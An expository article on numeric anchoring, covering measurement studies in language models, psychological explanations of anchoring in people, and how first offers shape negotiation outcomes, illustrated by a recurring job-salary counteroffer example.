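# Numeric anchoring in language models that give negotiation advice

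## Anchors, offers and advice: the basic terms

Anchoring is the shift of a numeric judgement toward a number seen beforehand. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s, mostly by asking for estimates of quantities that few people know. Negotiation researchers became interested in it because most haggling over money begins when somebody names a figure. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, can show a similar shift, in which the numbers in an answer tend to move toward a number in the prompt. This matters to anyone who asks such a system what to bid for a house or how to answer an employer's offer.

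Suppose a job candidate with an offer of $95,000 describes the job to a chat model, mentions the offer and asks what to counter. The model would have valued the job at $120,000 from the description alone, but may well give a lower figure after seeing the offer. Whether that is a mistake depends on how informative the $95,000 is about the job. Working that out takes some care, so this section defines the terms first.

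### Anchors and baselines

The $95,000 is an anchor, a number that is presented before a judgement and may move the judgement toward it. The $120,000 is the unanchored baseline, the answer the same person or model gives without an anchor. Without a baseline, we cannot tell whether an answer of, say, $112,000 has moved.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built their anchoring test around this comparison. In one example, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must choose a budget level from 0% to 100% for promoting a new service. A second prompt adds only a question asking whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. Any systematic difference between the two sets of answers comes from that question. Psychologists usually need a separate group for each condition because people remember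 their first answer. A model can serve as its own control because it can start each session afresh, but its answers vary from run to run, so one pair proves little. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) generally put each question to a model 100 times per condition.

Anchors can be irrelevant or informative. An irrelevant anchor carries no information about the quantity being estimated. For example, Huang and colleagues told models that a slot machine had stopped on 114 and then asked for the weight of a pelican. An appraisal, the salary of the last person in the post, or a real offer is an informative anchor because it carries some evidence about the quantity. The candidate's $95,000 offer is informative because an employer who offers that much will presumably pay at least that much. The evidence is slanted, though, because the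 employer chose the figure hoping to keep the salary low. Whether a number is informative depends on what it refers to, so if the candidate had mentioned taking the number 95 bus to the interview, that 95 would have been irrelevant.

In one common type of test question, the anchor is hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant. Huang and colleagues also asked models how many fjords Norway has, and whether the number was higher or lower than 2,500. The question makes no claim about the number of fjords, but a reader might reasonably assume that nobody would choose 2,500 if the answer were nine. Researchers who want an irrelevant anchor therefore try to make it obvious that the number is random.

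Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made anchoring famous with an experiment published in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25% in the group that received a 10 and 45% in the group that received a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) uses the gap between the two groups as a human benchmark for language models.

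Anchoring also occurs when the number is part of the question. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) presents a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people. Respondents were asked whether there were more or fewer than 65 African countries in the United Nations, or more or fewer than 12. Mean estimates were 48.22 after the high number and 26.36 after the low one, though some respondents may have taken the number for a hint.

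Psychologists use "anchoring" to mean the procedure of showing someone a number, the resulting shift in that person's judgment, or the mental process that causes the shift. They disagree about how that process works, even in people. For language models, the safest starting point is the shift, because anyone can measure it.

### Measuring the shift

The standard measure of anchoring comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They first had a calibration group estimate a set of quantities with no anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors. This made the anchors about equally extreme across questions, so they could pool the results. New participants judged whether the true value was above or below an anchor, then gave their own estimate. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs the study for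 use with models, reports 15 quantities, 53 students in the calibration group and 103 in the anchored group.

The anchoring index divides the distance between the two groups' estimates by the distance between their anchors:

Anchoring index = (median estimate under the high anchor − median estimate under the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and 1 means that the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. In the salary case, suppose a researcher runs the candidate's prompt many times with an offer of $90,000 and many times with an offer of $150,000, and the median valuations are $112,000 and $130,000 respectively. The index is then (130,000 − 112,000) ÷ (150,000 − 90,000) = 0.3.

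For comparison, the wheel-of-fortune medians give 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. *Fooling with facts* (2019) reports that Jacowitz and Kahneman's mean was 0.49. Its own large online experiment found a mean of 0.61, with anchors that usually told participants something about the quantity's past size. The index also varies widely by question. In *Twin-2K-500*, anchors of 85 and 1,000 feet for the height of the tallest redwood tree produced mean estimates of 165.00 and 839.18 feet. That gives an index of about 0.74 (using means, although the standard index uses medians), against about 0.41 for the African countries question in the same dataset. So a single figure for how anchored people are does not mean much, and the same caution applies to a model.

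The index does not use the baseline, and this matters for negotiation. In the worked example the baseline is $120,000, so the low anchor pulled the valuation down by $8,000 out of a possible $30,000 and the high anchor pulled it up by $10,000 out of $30,000, which is fairly even. A model that answers $102,000 after the low offer and $120,000 after the high one would also have an index of 0.3, but the high offer had no effect on its answer and the low one moved it 60% of the way from the baseline to the anchor. This second model would serve a candidate much worse, because candidates nearly always face a low number from an employer.

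Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of the index because some models moved away from the anchors on a few questions. This removes the sign, so a model that moves away from its anchors scores like one that moves toward them. The index also doesn't measure how often a model repeats the suggested number exactly. The share of answers that do so is called the adoption rate.

### The terms of a bargain

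Besides a valuation, the candidate needs a reservation price, which is the worst price at which a party would still agree to a deal. If another firm has offered $100,000 for a job the candidate likes equally well, the candidate's reservation price is $100,000. *Beyond the First Offer* (Lipp, Smolinski and Kesting, 2023) cites a definition of the term as the point of indifference between accepting and ending the negotiation. The employer also has a reservation price, in this case $130,000, the most the hiring manager can offer.

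The prices between the two reservation prices, from $100,000 to $130,000, form the bargaining range, also called the zone of possible agreement. Both sides would prefer any price in it to no deal. The width of the range limits how much a bad number can cost someone who does reach a deal. It is $30,000 here, but only $5,000 in an example on the *reservation point* page of Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, where a candidate would accept $70,000 or more and the employer would pay up to $75,000. Rowe points out in *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT course sheet, that the range can also be negative. If the manager's ceiling were $97,000, no salary would suit both sides, and the talks would fail unless somebody's reservation price changed.

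A party's target price is the price it hopes to reach. Oesch and Galinsky, in *First offers in negotiations*, describe it as the ideal or most preferred outcome. Suppose the candidate's target price is $125,000.

The first offer is the first figure that either side proposes, here the employer's $95,000. It can be hard to say which figure came first. Oesch and Galinsky give the example of a house, whose list price is officially the first offer, although the buyer's opening bid can also count as one. A salary range in a job advertisement raises the same difficulty. Oesch and Galinsky also note that a first offer can be both information for the person who receives it and an anchor set by the person who makes it. The $95,000 is both, and although the candidate will not accept it because it is below their reservation price, it can still influence the rest of the negotiation.

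A counteroffer is the figure that the other side proposes in reply. Lipp and colleagues treat it as a second anchor, which influences the party who made the first offer. A candidate's counteroffer also caps the salary, since an employer has no reason to pay more than the candidate asks. A candidate who counters with $110,000 gives up the top $20,000 of the bargaining range before hearing a reply, and will probably never know it, whereas a counteroffer of $125,000 keeps most of the range open.

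In practice, neither side knows the other's reservation price, and each has to guess it from the offers. A negotiator's own reservation price may not be fixed either. Lipp and colleagues cite evidence that a seller's first offer can shift the price at which a buyer would walk away. So if a candidate asks a model for the lowest acceptable salary, the $95,000 might shift that number too.

### How a language model produces a number

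A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the model uses the text so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. This is written Pr(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁), the probability of token xᵢ given all the tokens before it. The system selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. It produces a recommended salary in this way, one token at a time, and each token depends on everything in the prompt, including the job description and the $95,000. No step in the procedure excludes numbers that should not affect the recommendation. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, works in the same way, except that its answer also depends on those steps.

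Instead of collecting one answer at a time, researchers can measure how an anchor changes the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. Valencia-Clavijo gave six small, older models questions like the one about African countries, with anchors including 10 and 65, and computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%. In most cases the higher anchor shifted the whole distribution toward higher answers. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used a tighter control. They put a sentence about a slot machine before a multiple-choice question, then replaced the slot machine's number with a string of X's that took up the same number of tokens. In all four models they tested, the low number lowered the probability-weighted average answer and the high number raised it. These models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current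 standards, so the experiment shows how a number can affect a model's answers but not how large the effect would be in a leading model.

A model must be sensitive to the prompt to be useful. If its output did not depend on the $95,000, it could not give sensible advice about how to respond to that figure. But the figure can also affect the model's valuation, when the candidate wanted it to affect only the tactics.

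### What the user asks for, and where the number comes from

The candidate might ask the model to estimate what a job like this pays, to recommend a counteroffer, or to negotiate with the employer directly. An anchor can affect each of these differently. A model could hold its estimate at $120,000 and still recommend countering at $115,000, on the grounds that a bigger jump from $95,000 might end the talks. That could be bad tactics, but the valuation would not be distorted. Researchers who record only the recommended counteroffer cannot distinguish bad tactics from a distorted valuation.

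An adviser is a model that recommends a number or a move to a person, who then decides, while a delegate exchanges offers itself on the person's behalf. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) tested both in a bargaining game with several players. The adviser proposed making an offer, or accepting or rejecting someone else's, and gave a reason. The player could change the proposal before sending it. The delegate acted alone, and the player could read its reasons but not veto its moves. The experiment also tested a coach, which commented on a move the player had already drafted. A coach always starts from the user's own number, so a job candidate who drafts a low counteroffer has supplied an anchor before the coaching begins.

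An anchor can come from the user, from the counterpart as quoted by the user, or from the counterpart directly. If the user says "I was thinking of asking for $105,000" and the model agrees, it may be anchored, or it may be showing sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with what a user says or seems to want, at the cost of accuracy. If the user reports that "they offered $95,000", the number comes from someone whose interests run against the user's, so leaning toward it is not obviously sycophancy. A delegate normally receives numbers from the counterpart directly. The employer, or the employer's own model, offers $95,000, then $97,000, then $98,500, and each figure becomes part of the text from which the delegate produces its next offer. A user who is only getting advice can consider a suggested $105,000 and decide to ask for more, but a delegate like the one in *Choose Your Agent* sends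 its offer before the user can review it.

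## Why people's estimates move toward an anchor

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for anchoring in people, and they suggest different remedies. One is that people stop thinking too soon, in which case more time should help the job candidate from the previous section, who anchors on the $95,000 offer. Another is that the offer brings the wrong facts to mind. The candidate would then need different facts, which more time may not supply.

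### Insufficient adjustment

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too early. Jacowitz and Kahneman later suggested that people stop at the edge of their range of acceptable answers nearest the anchor. Suppose a candidate finds any salary from $110,000 to $130,000 plausible for a job. The candidate would adjust up from an anchor of $95,000 to about $110,000, or down from an anchor of $150,000 to about $130,000.

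In 2001, Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich turned the idea that people adjust from an anchor into a step-by-step model. A person checks whether the current number seems plausible, moves it if it does not, checks again, and stops at the first number that seems plausible. They applied the model to self-generated anchors, which people come up with themselves. For example, someone guessing the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C because they know that water freezes at that temperature, and that vodka must freeze at a lower one.

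People's reports of their own thinking fit the model. In a price negotiation task by Frech and colleagues (2020), participants wrote down every number they considered, and the numbers moved away from the anchor in smaller and smaller steps. But asking people to write down each number may encourage them to think in steps.

The model also implies that people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in four studies with 898 participants, registering their analysis plans in advance. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below some number. Half had a limit of about two minutes and took a median of 124 seconds, compared with 266 for the others. Estimates after high and low anchors differed by 1,629 km in the hurried group and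 1,507 km in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. In another study, which reused questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman, hurried participants answered in about 4 seconds instead of 10 and showed no more anchoring than the others. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02.

This does not quite refute the model, because the model never specified how long a step takes. Röseler and colleagues still favour a form of adjustment in which people move back toward the anchor as well as away from it. They also found that anchoring depends on how people give their estimates. When participants marked the distance between two cities on an on-screen line instead of typing a number, their estimates moved away from the anchors.

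Anchors that are already plausible also shift estimates, as Strack and Mussweiler point out in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*. This is hard to explain if people adjust only until they reach the edge of the acceptable range, because they start inside it. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) offers another reason people stop short, which is that they avoid adjustments that feel extreme.

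### Selective accessibility

Strack and Mussweiler proposed that the shift begins when people compare the anchor with the quantity they are estimating. Someone who has to say whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks considers whether it might cost exactly that, and so recalls facts that fit, such as the price of a Mercedes. These facts are still fresh in mind when the person estimates the price, so the estimate is higher. On this account, a candidate who receives a low salary offer would think of reasons the employer could fill the job cheaply.

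In a test of this idea, 32 students answered questions about the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral. Some compared the height of the Gate with either 150 or 25 metres and then estimated its height. Others made the same comparison but then estimated its width. The instructions said that the numbers were random. The estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 1.75 standard deviations when both questions were about the same dimension, but by only 0.24 when the dimension changed. This difference could arise because the comparison brings to mind facts about height, which are of little use for judging width. A number that merely stays in mind cannot explain it, because the numbers were the same in both cases. However, with eight students per condition, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

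More direct evidence came from a word recognition experiment described by Bahník and Strack (2016) in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*. People recognised the names of luxury cars more readily after comparing car prices with a high anchor. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, did not find this effect in four experiments, or in a fifth that used a different method. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, participants gave an example from the relevant category after the comparison, and the anchor did not bring matching examples to mind. Röseler and colleagues regard the model as falsified. That may be too strong, since people could recall biased facts in ways that these tests miss, but the model has lost its best evidence.

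### Distortion of the scale

In 2012 Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued that an anchor changes how large other numbers feel to people without changing their beliefs about the object. Someone might normally think 1,000 pounds is a reasonable weight for a giraffe. After they consider a much smaller weight, 1,000 pounds feels heavier, so they choose a lower number to express the same impression.

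In one set of experiments, estimating a raccoon's weight influenced people's later estimates of a giraffe's, although knowing the first is little help in estimating the second. In later work, a price anchor shifted estimates of a camera's price about as much whether people had compared the anchor with the price of a GPS device or with the camera's. This result is hard to explain by selective accessibility, because facts about GPS devices should not help much in pricing a camera.

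If anchors work by distorting the scale, then other numbers on the same scale should cancel the effect. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested this with 512 people in Prague. For each of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, an on-screen slot machine produced a random number from 1 to 1,000, and participants said whether the object measured more or less than that many metres. They then estimated all 13 in the same order, so twelve other questions came between each anchor and its estimate. Estimates were still about 234 metres higher with the highest possible anchor than with the lowest, an anchoring index of roughly 0.23. The anchor for the preceding object had no clear effect.

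Participants could have formed an estimate while the scale was still distorted and remembered it later. But then it should matter which object they compare with the anchor, and the camera experiment suggests that it hardly does. Bahník also cites studies in which anchors still influenced estimates after a week, and valuations of goods after eight weeks. So an offer may still influence a candidate who waits until the next day to respond.

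### A rational use of limited time

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, working with Noah Goodman, started from the observation that thinking takes time. More adjustment makes an estimate more accurate, but each step gains less than the one before. In simplified form, a sensible person chooses the number of steps n that minimises

Total cost = cost of the error remaining after n steps + (n × cost of one step)

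Suppose the candidate starts at $95,000 and is heading for $120,000, and that each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The first four steps improve the estimate by $5,000, $4,000, $3,200 and $2,560. If a step is worth the effort only when it improves the estimate by at least $3,000, the candidate should stop after three steps, at $107,200, which is still $12,800 too low. If each step took half the effort, the threshold would fall to $1,500, and the candidate should take six steps and reach about $113,400.

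A person who reasons as well as possible under these limits will therefore still show anchoring. According to *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018), the full model accounts for ten known findings about anchoring. Lieder and colleagues then ran two experiments in which they separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less from the anchor when the time penalty was high and more when the error penalty was high, whether they had generated the anchor themselves or received it from the experimenter.

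Röseler and colleagues object that this task was so unlike a normal anchoring experiment that it may have measured something else. Their studies of time pressure are also evidence against the model, although a deadline is not quite the same as a price on each second.

More than one of these explanations can be true. In *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) base the claim in their title on eye movements during estimation tasks. But each explanation has at least one serious result against it. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* that no theory is generally accepted as explaining the whole range of anchoring effects.

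### How strong and how replicable the effect is

The anchoring effect is much better established than any explanation of it. Jacowitz and Kahneman's mean index of 0.49 included a question about the length of the Mississippi. The median estimate was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 miles after an anchor of 70 and 1,500 miles after an anchor of 2,000, which gives an index of 0.62. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated four of the study's questions for the Many Labs project, which ran the same set of experiments on 36 samples with more than 6,000 people. Anchoring appeared on all four questions and was stronger than in the original study.

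Researchers tend to publish their successes, so a long list of positive results can mislead. Röseler and colleagues therefore collected raw data from 96 published and unpublished studies, with 88,914 estimates by 21,359 people. They found no difference in anchoring between published and unpublished studies, or between studies with and without a plan registered in advance.

The most recent meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 results, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations, and it remained large after corrections for publication bias. If estimates follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means the average estimate in the high-anchor group is higher than about 80% of estimates in the low-anchor group. However, the results varied a great deal, and about 94% of the variation reflected real differences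 between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

Much of that variation depends on where the number comes from. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports weaker or absent effects for random numbers, for anchors on a different dimension and for incidental numbers, which people see without having to compare them with anything. Clayton Critcher and Gilovich reported in 2008 that people would pay more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Later work has not supported effects of this kind. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* reaches that conclusion and cites a meta-analysis and new experiments by David Shanks and colleagues that agree. An incidental number, such as the number of the bus a candidate takes to an interview, therefore probably won't affect the negotiation.

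Anchors also affect the prices people would pay or accept less than is commonly believed. In a famous 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had students compare the prices of ordinary goods with the last two digits of their social security numbers, and students with high digits offered much more. Collins recounts in *Replicating anchoring effects* that Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very weak effects for goods and none for lotteries. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found a moderate effect overall, smaller than early studies had reported.

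Anchors still influence real payments. *Anchoring in Payment* reports sixteen field studies in which 21,997 people chose how much to pay. Low anchors had more influence than high ones. The monetary gap between two anchors mattered less than the gap between their positions in the range of amounts people typically paid. Several features that earlier researchers thought would strengthen an anchor, including a more precise number, made no difference.

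### Experts

Anchoring can also affect people who know their subject. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents to value a real house. The agents could inspect it and received the usual information, including the prices of neighbouring properties. The actual listing price was $74,900, but the researchers gave different participants a listing price of $65,900, $71,900, $77,900 or $83,900. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) reports that the agents' appraisals differed by more than $7,000 between conditions, almost 10% of the value of the house. Dividing this difference by the $18,000 between the lowest and highest listing prices gives an anchoring index of about 0.4. Some of the movement may have been sensible, because a listing price is informative, but the agents had plenty of better evidence.

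In 2006, Birte Englich, Mussweiler and Strack used dice to produce anchors that participants had no reason to consider informative. Legal professionals in Germany read about a shoplifting case and then rolled a pair of dice that the researchers had loaded to total 3 or 9. The participants said whether the sentence should be higher or lower than that number of months, and then set a sentence. It averaged 5.28 months after a 3 and 7.81 months after a 9, again an index of about 0.4. The participants were deciding a hypothetical case from written material, so the experiment does not establish that dice would sway a real court. In real cases the number comes from a prosecutor, and *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter, describes a study in which prosecutors' demands influenced trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience.

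Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences possibly making court rulings biased* summarises a meta-analysis of such legal studies. The effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with an unanchored control group and 0.91 in studies without one. The second figure is larger because those studies compare a high anchor with a low one, and so include the pull in both directions. The meta-analysis also found signs of publication bias and some indication that expertise changes the effect, so the true figures may be lower, especially for experienced lawyers.

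### What weakens anchoring, and what does little

Knowledge reduces anchoring if it is specific enough. Strack and Mussweiler argued that someone who believes the Mississippi is exactly 2,350 miles long can give that answer whatever the anchor. An estate agent knows a lot about houses but not the right price of this one, which would explain why expertise protects people less than one would hope. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the large meta-analysis, adds a new preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, in which knowledge affected the size of the shift. Jacowitz and Kahneman also found more anchoring on questions that people felt less sure about. For the candidate, this is a reason to look up comparable salaries before hearing any offer.

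Warning people about an anchor seems to do little to reduce its effect. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer cite experiments in which Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1996) told people that the anchor might distort their answers and in which direction, but the effect was no smaller. Obviously absurd anchors also affect estimates. People gave higher estimates of Gandhi's age after considering whether he had lived to 140.

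The evidence on whether incentives reduce anchoring is mixed. A prize for the best estimate made no difference in Wilson's experiments. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found smaller effects in studies that offered incentives, but those studies may have differed in other ways. The new experiment in *50 Years of Anchoring* found no such reduction. There is little data to settle the matter, since only 694 of the 21,359 people in the dataset that Röseler and colleagues assembled received money for accuracy.

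An organisation also cannot pick out people who resist anchors and have them negotiate. Someone who resists an anchor on one question may well follow the next one. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues found that existing tests do not measure a stable personal tendency.

The best-known remedy for anchoring is to "consider the opposite", which here means listing reasons why the anchor is wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested it on 60 car experts, mostly mechanics, at their workplaces. An experimenter brought in a ten-year-old Opel and asked what it was worth, supposedly to decide whether to repair a dent. He told some experts that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks, and told others about 5,000. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Half of the participants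 had to argue against the experimenter's figure before giving their own estimate, and this reduced the anchor's effect.

The mechanics may have been being polite, since it is awkward to tell a customer that his car is worth much less than he thinks, and being asked for objections allowed them to disagree. Politeness is a less plausible explanation for the results of an earlier experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson. Participants compared the chance of a Republican winning the next presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number, an anchor nobody had any reason to defend. The anchor had a significant effect on people who listed no reasons and on those who listed a reason that fitted it, but no effect on those who listed a reason against it.

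It therefore matters whether a person's reasons support the anchor or count against it. A candidate who tries to understand the $95,000 offer by thinking of the tight budget and the junior title is listing reasons that support the anchor. To counteract the anchor, the candidate would have to ask why $95,000 might be too low.

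## What the first offer does in negotiations between people

In negotiations, too, people resist a number better when they think about facts that count against it. Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), in *First offers as anchors*, ran three experiments in which pairs of MBA students bargained over a price, face to face or by email. Whoever made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better deal, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. But the advantage largely disappeared when the recipient concentrated on information inconsistent with the offer.

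### What the recipient thinks about

In the first experiment, some recipients thought about the opener's alternatives (what the opener could do if the talks failed), while others received no such instruction. In the second, recipients thought about either the opener's reservation price or target price. In the third, they thought about either their own target or alternatives.

Two meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, allow a comparison of these groups. Orr and Guthrie, in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, give the correlation between first offer and final price for recipients who thought about inconsistent facts. The correlations for the other groups can be calculated from effect sizes in the newest meta-analysis, *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025).

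| What the recipient thought about | Pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 19 | 0.93 |
| Opener's alternatives | 19 | 0.30 |
| Opener's target price | 16 | 0.80 |
| Opener's reservation price | 16 | 0.40 |
| Own alternatives | 20 | 0.85 |
| Own target price | 20 | 0.34 |

(Petrowsky and colleagues list the first two figures the other way round. This is probably a slip, since it contradicts both Orr and Guthrie and the original abstract.)

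Oesch and Galinsky explain the pattern by whether what a negotiator thinks about is consistent with the offer. When a seller opens high, the seller's hoped-for price and the buyer's own poor alternatives are consistent with that offer, while the lowest price the seller would take and the price the buyer hopes to pay are not.

For the job candidate with the $95,000 offer, this means thinking about the $125,000 target or how much the employer could afford. The candidate also needs to remember the other firm's $100,000, because it determines when to walk away. But $100,000 is close to the employer's figure, so thinking mainly about the fallback does little to reduce the offer's influence.

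The numbers are rough because each group had so few pairs. A correlation of 0.40 among 16 pairs is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.75. Together, the experiments are good evidence that the right focus weakens the first offer's influence, but not that it removes it. In the second experiment, openers still did 0.48 standard deviations better than recipients who thought about the opener's reservation price, and 1.47 better than recipients who thought about the opener's target.

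Oesch and Galinsky report that negotiators who focus on their targets make more extreme first offers and get better deals, but that more extreme first offers also leave negotiators less satisfied with the result.

### How closely prices follow first offers

Orr and Guthrie pooled 19 results from 16 articles and found a correlation of 0.497 between the anchor and the outcome. Squaring this gives about 0.25, so differences in the anchor account for roughly a quarter of the variation in outcomes. Most of the anchors were first offers, but some were other numbers.

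The change in final price per extra dollar in the first offer equals the correlation times the spread of final prices, divided by the spread of first offers. Orr and Guthrie's claim that each extra dollar goes with about fifty cents in the final price therefore does not follow from the correlation of 0.497. If first offers for a job typically varied by $10,000 and final salaries by $4,000, that correlation would mean about twenty cents per dollar.

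The correlation was 0.54 when the recipient had little other information and 0.38 when the recipient knew something about the other side's position. That fits the finding that knowledge reduces anchoring, though the margins of error overlap. Orr and Guthrie report a correlation of only 0.37 for experienced negotiators, but this figure deserves little weight. The two studies of experts they list have correlations of 0.78 and 0.39, which cannot average 0.37, and one of them, in which mechanics priced an old Opel, wasn't a negotiation.

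Petrowsky and colleagues had far more data, with 374 effects from 90 studies and 16,334 participants. They found a correlation of 0.62 between first offers and outcomes. They also found that people who moved first did better than people who moved second by 0.42 standard deviations, which is equivalent to about 60 negotiators in 100 benefiting from going first.

The evidence that a higher opening offer brings a higher price is much stronger than the evidence that moving first helps. Petrowsky and colleagues applied several corrections for publication bias, and the corrected estimates of the first-mover advantage ranged from −0.13 to 0.32. The correlation between opening offers and final prices was much more robust to these corrections. One reason may be that some first movers open boldly and others timidly, and a timid opening can hurt the person who makes it.

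Of the 90 studies, 77 used Western samples. Brian Gunia and colleagues (2013) tested whether the advantage of moving first also holds elsewhere. According to figures listed by Petrowsky and colleagues, first movers in Thailand did better by 1.38 standard deviations in single-issue negotiations and by 1.03 in four-issue ones. The advantage was 0.78 in an international sample and 0.60 in an American one. These experiments, with sample sizes between 22 and 55, are too small to show that the effect is stronger in Thailand, but they suggest that it isn't limited to Americans.

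Gunia and colleagues also studied negotiators in a weak position. Galinsky, who worked on the study, told Columbia Business School that such negotiators could overcome their lack of power by making the first offer. However, in an American experiment with eight issues, the advantage of making the first offer depended on the kind of issue. It was 0.60 where one side's gain was the other's loss, 0.19 where the two sides could trade concessions, and 0.13 where they wanted the same thing.

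### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose a researcher studies the records of a hundred salary negotiations and finds that high first offers went with high final salaries. Anchoring is one of several possible explanations.

An employer with a large budget may open high, but would have paid well anyway. People who make the first offer may also do well because they were already in a stronger position. In experiments by Magee, Galinsky and Gruenfeld, reported in *Power, Propensity to Negotiate, and Moving First in Competitive Interactions*, people with more power were more inclined to start a negotiation. Oesch and Galinsky add that people with better alternatives are more likely to make the first offer, and that people in the role of job candidate are less likely to.

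A first offer is also a clue to the other side's reservation price, and such clues can affect the final price. Orr and Guthrie describe an experiment by William Bottom and Paul Paese in which buyers received a tip, before bargaining over a used truck, about what another customer would pay the seller. Those who heard $15,000 paid an average of $18,110, and those who heard $20,000 paid an average of $19,733. It is reasonable to pay more to a seller who has a better alternative, so this difference need not be a bias, although some of the tips were misleading.

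Finally, the first offer sets the starting point for concessions. Suppose the employer offers $95,000, the candidate asks for $125,000, and they split the difference:

Final salary = (first offer + counteroffer) ÷ 2 = ($95,000 + $125,000) ÷ 2 = $110,000

If the employer had opened at $105,000 and the candidate had still asked for $125,000, they would have settled on $115,000. The salary rises by fifty cents for every extra dollar in the first offer, even though the candidate's valuation, target and counteroffer stay the same. An anchoring index calculated from the final salaries would be 0.5.

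The two opening positions predict much of the final price, though negotiators don't always meet exactly in the middle. In an experiment by Dirk Van Poucke and Marc Buelens on the sale of a plant, the buyer's first offer had a correlation of 0.63 with the final price, so it explained about 40% of the variation. According to Orr and Guthrie, the first offer and the counteroffer together explained 57.6%.

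### Experiments that set the opening offer

Researchers can rule out some of these explanations, such as a generous budget or a confident personality, by choosing the first offer themselves and assigning it at random. Petrowsky and colleagues found 187 such comparisons, in which ambitious first offers produced outcomes 1.14 standard deviations better than moderate ones did. Some corrections for publication bias left this figure unchanged, but the lowest corrected estimate was 0.32. The size of the effect also depends on how far apart the researchers set the offers. The data predict a difference in outcomes of about 0.45 standard deviations when one offer is 10% higher than the other.

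Experiments differ on whether the first offer has more effect on counteroffers or on final prices. Henrik Kristensen and Tommy Gärling compared openings of 350,000 and 250,000 Swedish kronor and found a larger difference in counteroffers (3.61 standard deviations) than in final prices (2.24). Lipp and colleagues compared openings of $31 million and $23 million and found the reverse, a difference of only 0.31 standard deviations in counteroffers but 1.92 in final prices. One would expect this if the opening worked mainly through the concessions that followed, but the comparison had a sample of only 34.

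Raising the opening offer stops helping at some point. Yossi Maaravi and Sandra Segal asked people for counteroffers to opening prices between $9,000 and $21,000. In the results that Petrowsky and colleagues list, counteroffers were 3.83 standard deviations higher after an opening of $15,000 than after one of $9,000, but going from $15,000 to $21,000 added only 0.36. Recipients also liked the other party less the more that party asked for. A second experiment showed a similar plateau. Oesch and Galinsky cite another experiment in which the most effective openings lay outside the bargaining range, but not so far outside that the recipient could ignore them.

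An opening offer can change how a later offer feels. Russell Korobkin and Chris Guthrie had students consider a final offer of $12,000 to settle a dispute over a defective car, after an opening offer of either $2,000 or $10,000. The students with the lower opening offer were more likely to accept the $12,000, because it seemed generous by comparison. Likewise, a job candidate who is offered $95,000 and then $104,000 may be pleased with the second figure, even though it would have been disappointing as a first offer.

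Petrowsky and colleagues studied what recipients think when they get a first offer. They asked 1,052 people to play the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant, with a limit of $25 million. The seller opened at $21 million, $26 million, $31 million or $36 million. Higher openings led to higher counteroffers, but also made buyers think that a deal was less likely and the relationship worse. In a second experiment, 1,069 people negotiated several issues in the purchase of a café. The results were similar, but the effect on counteroffers was smaller.

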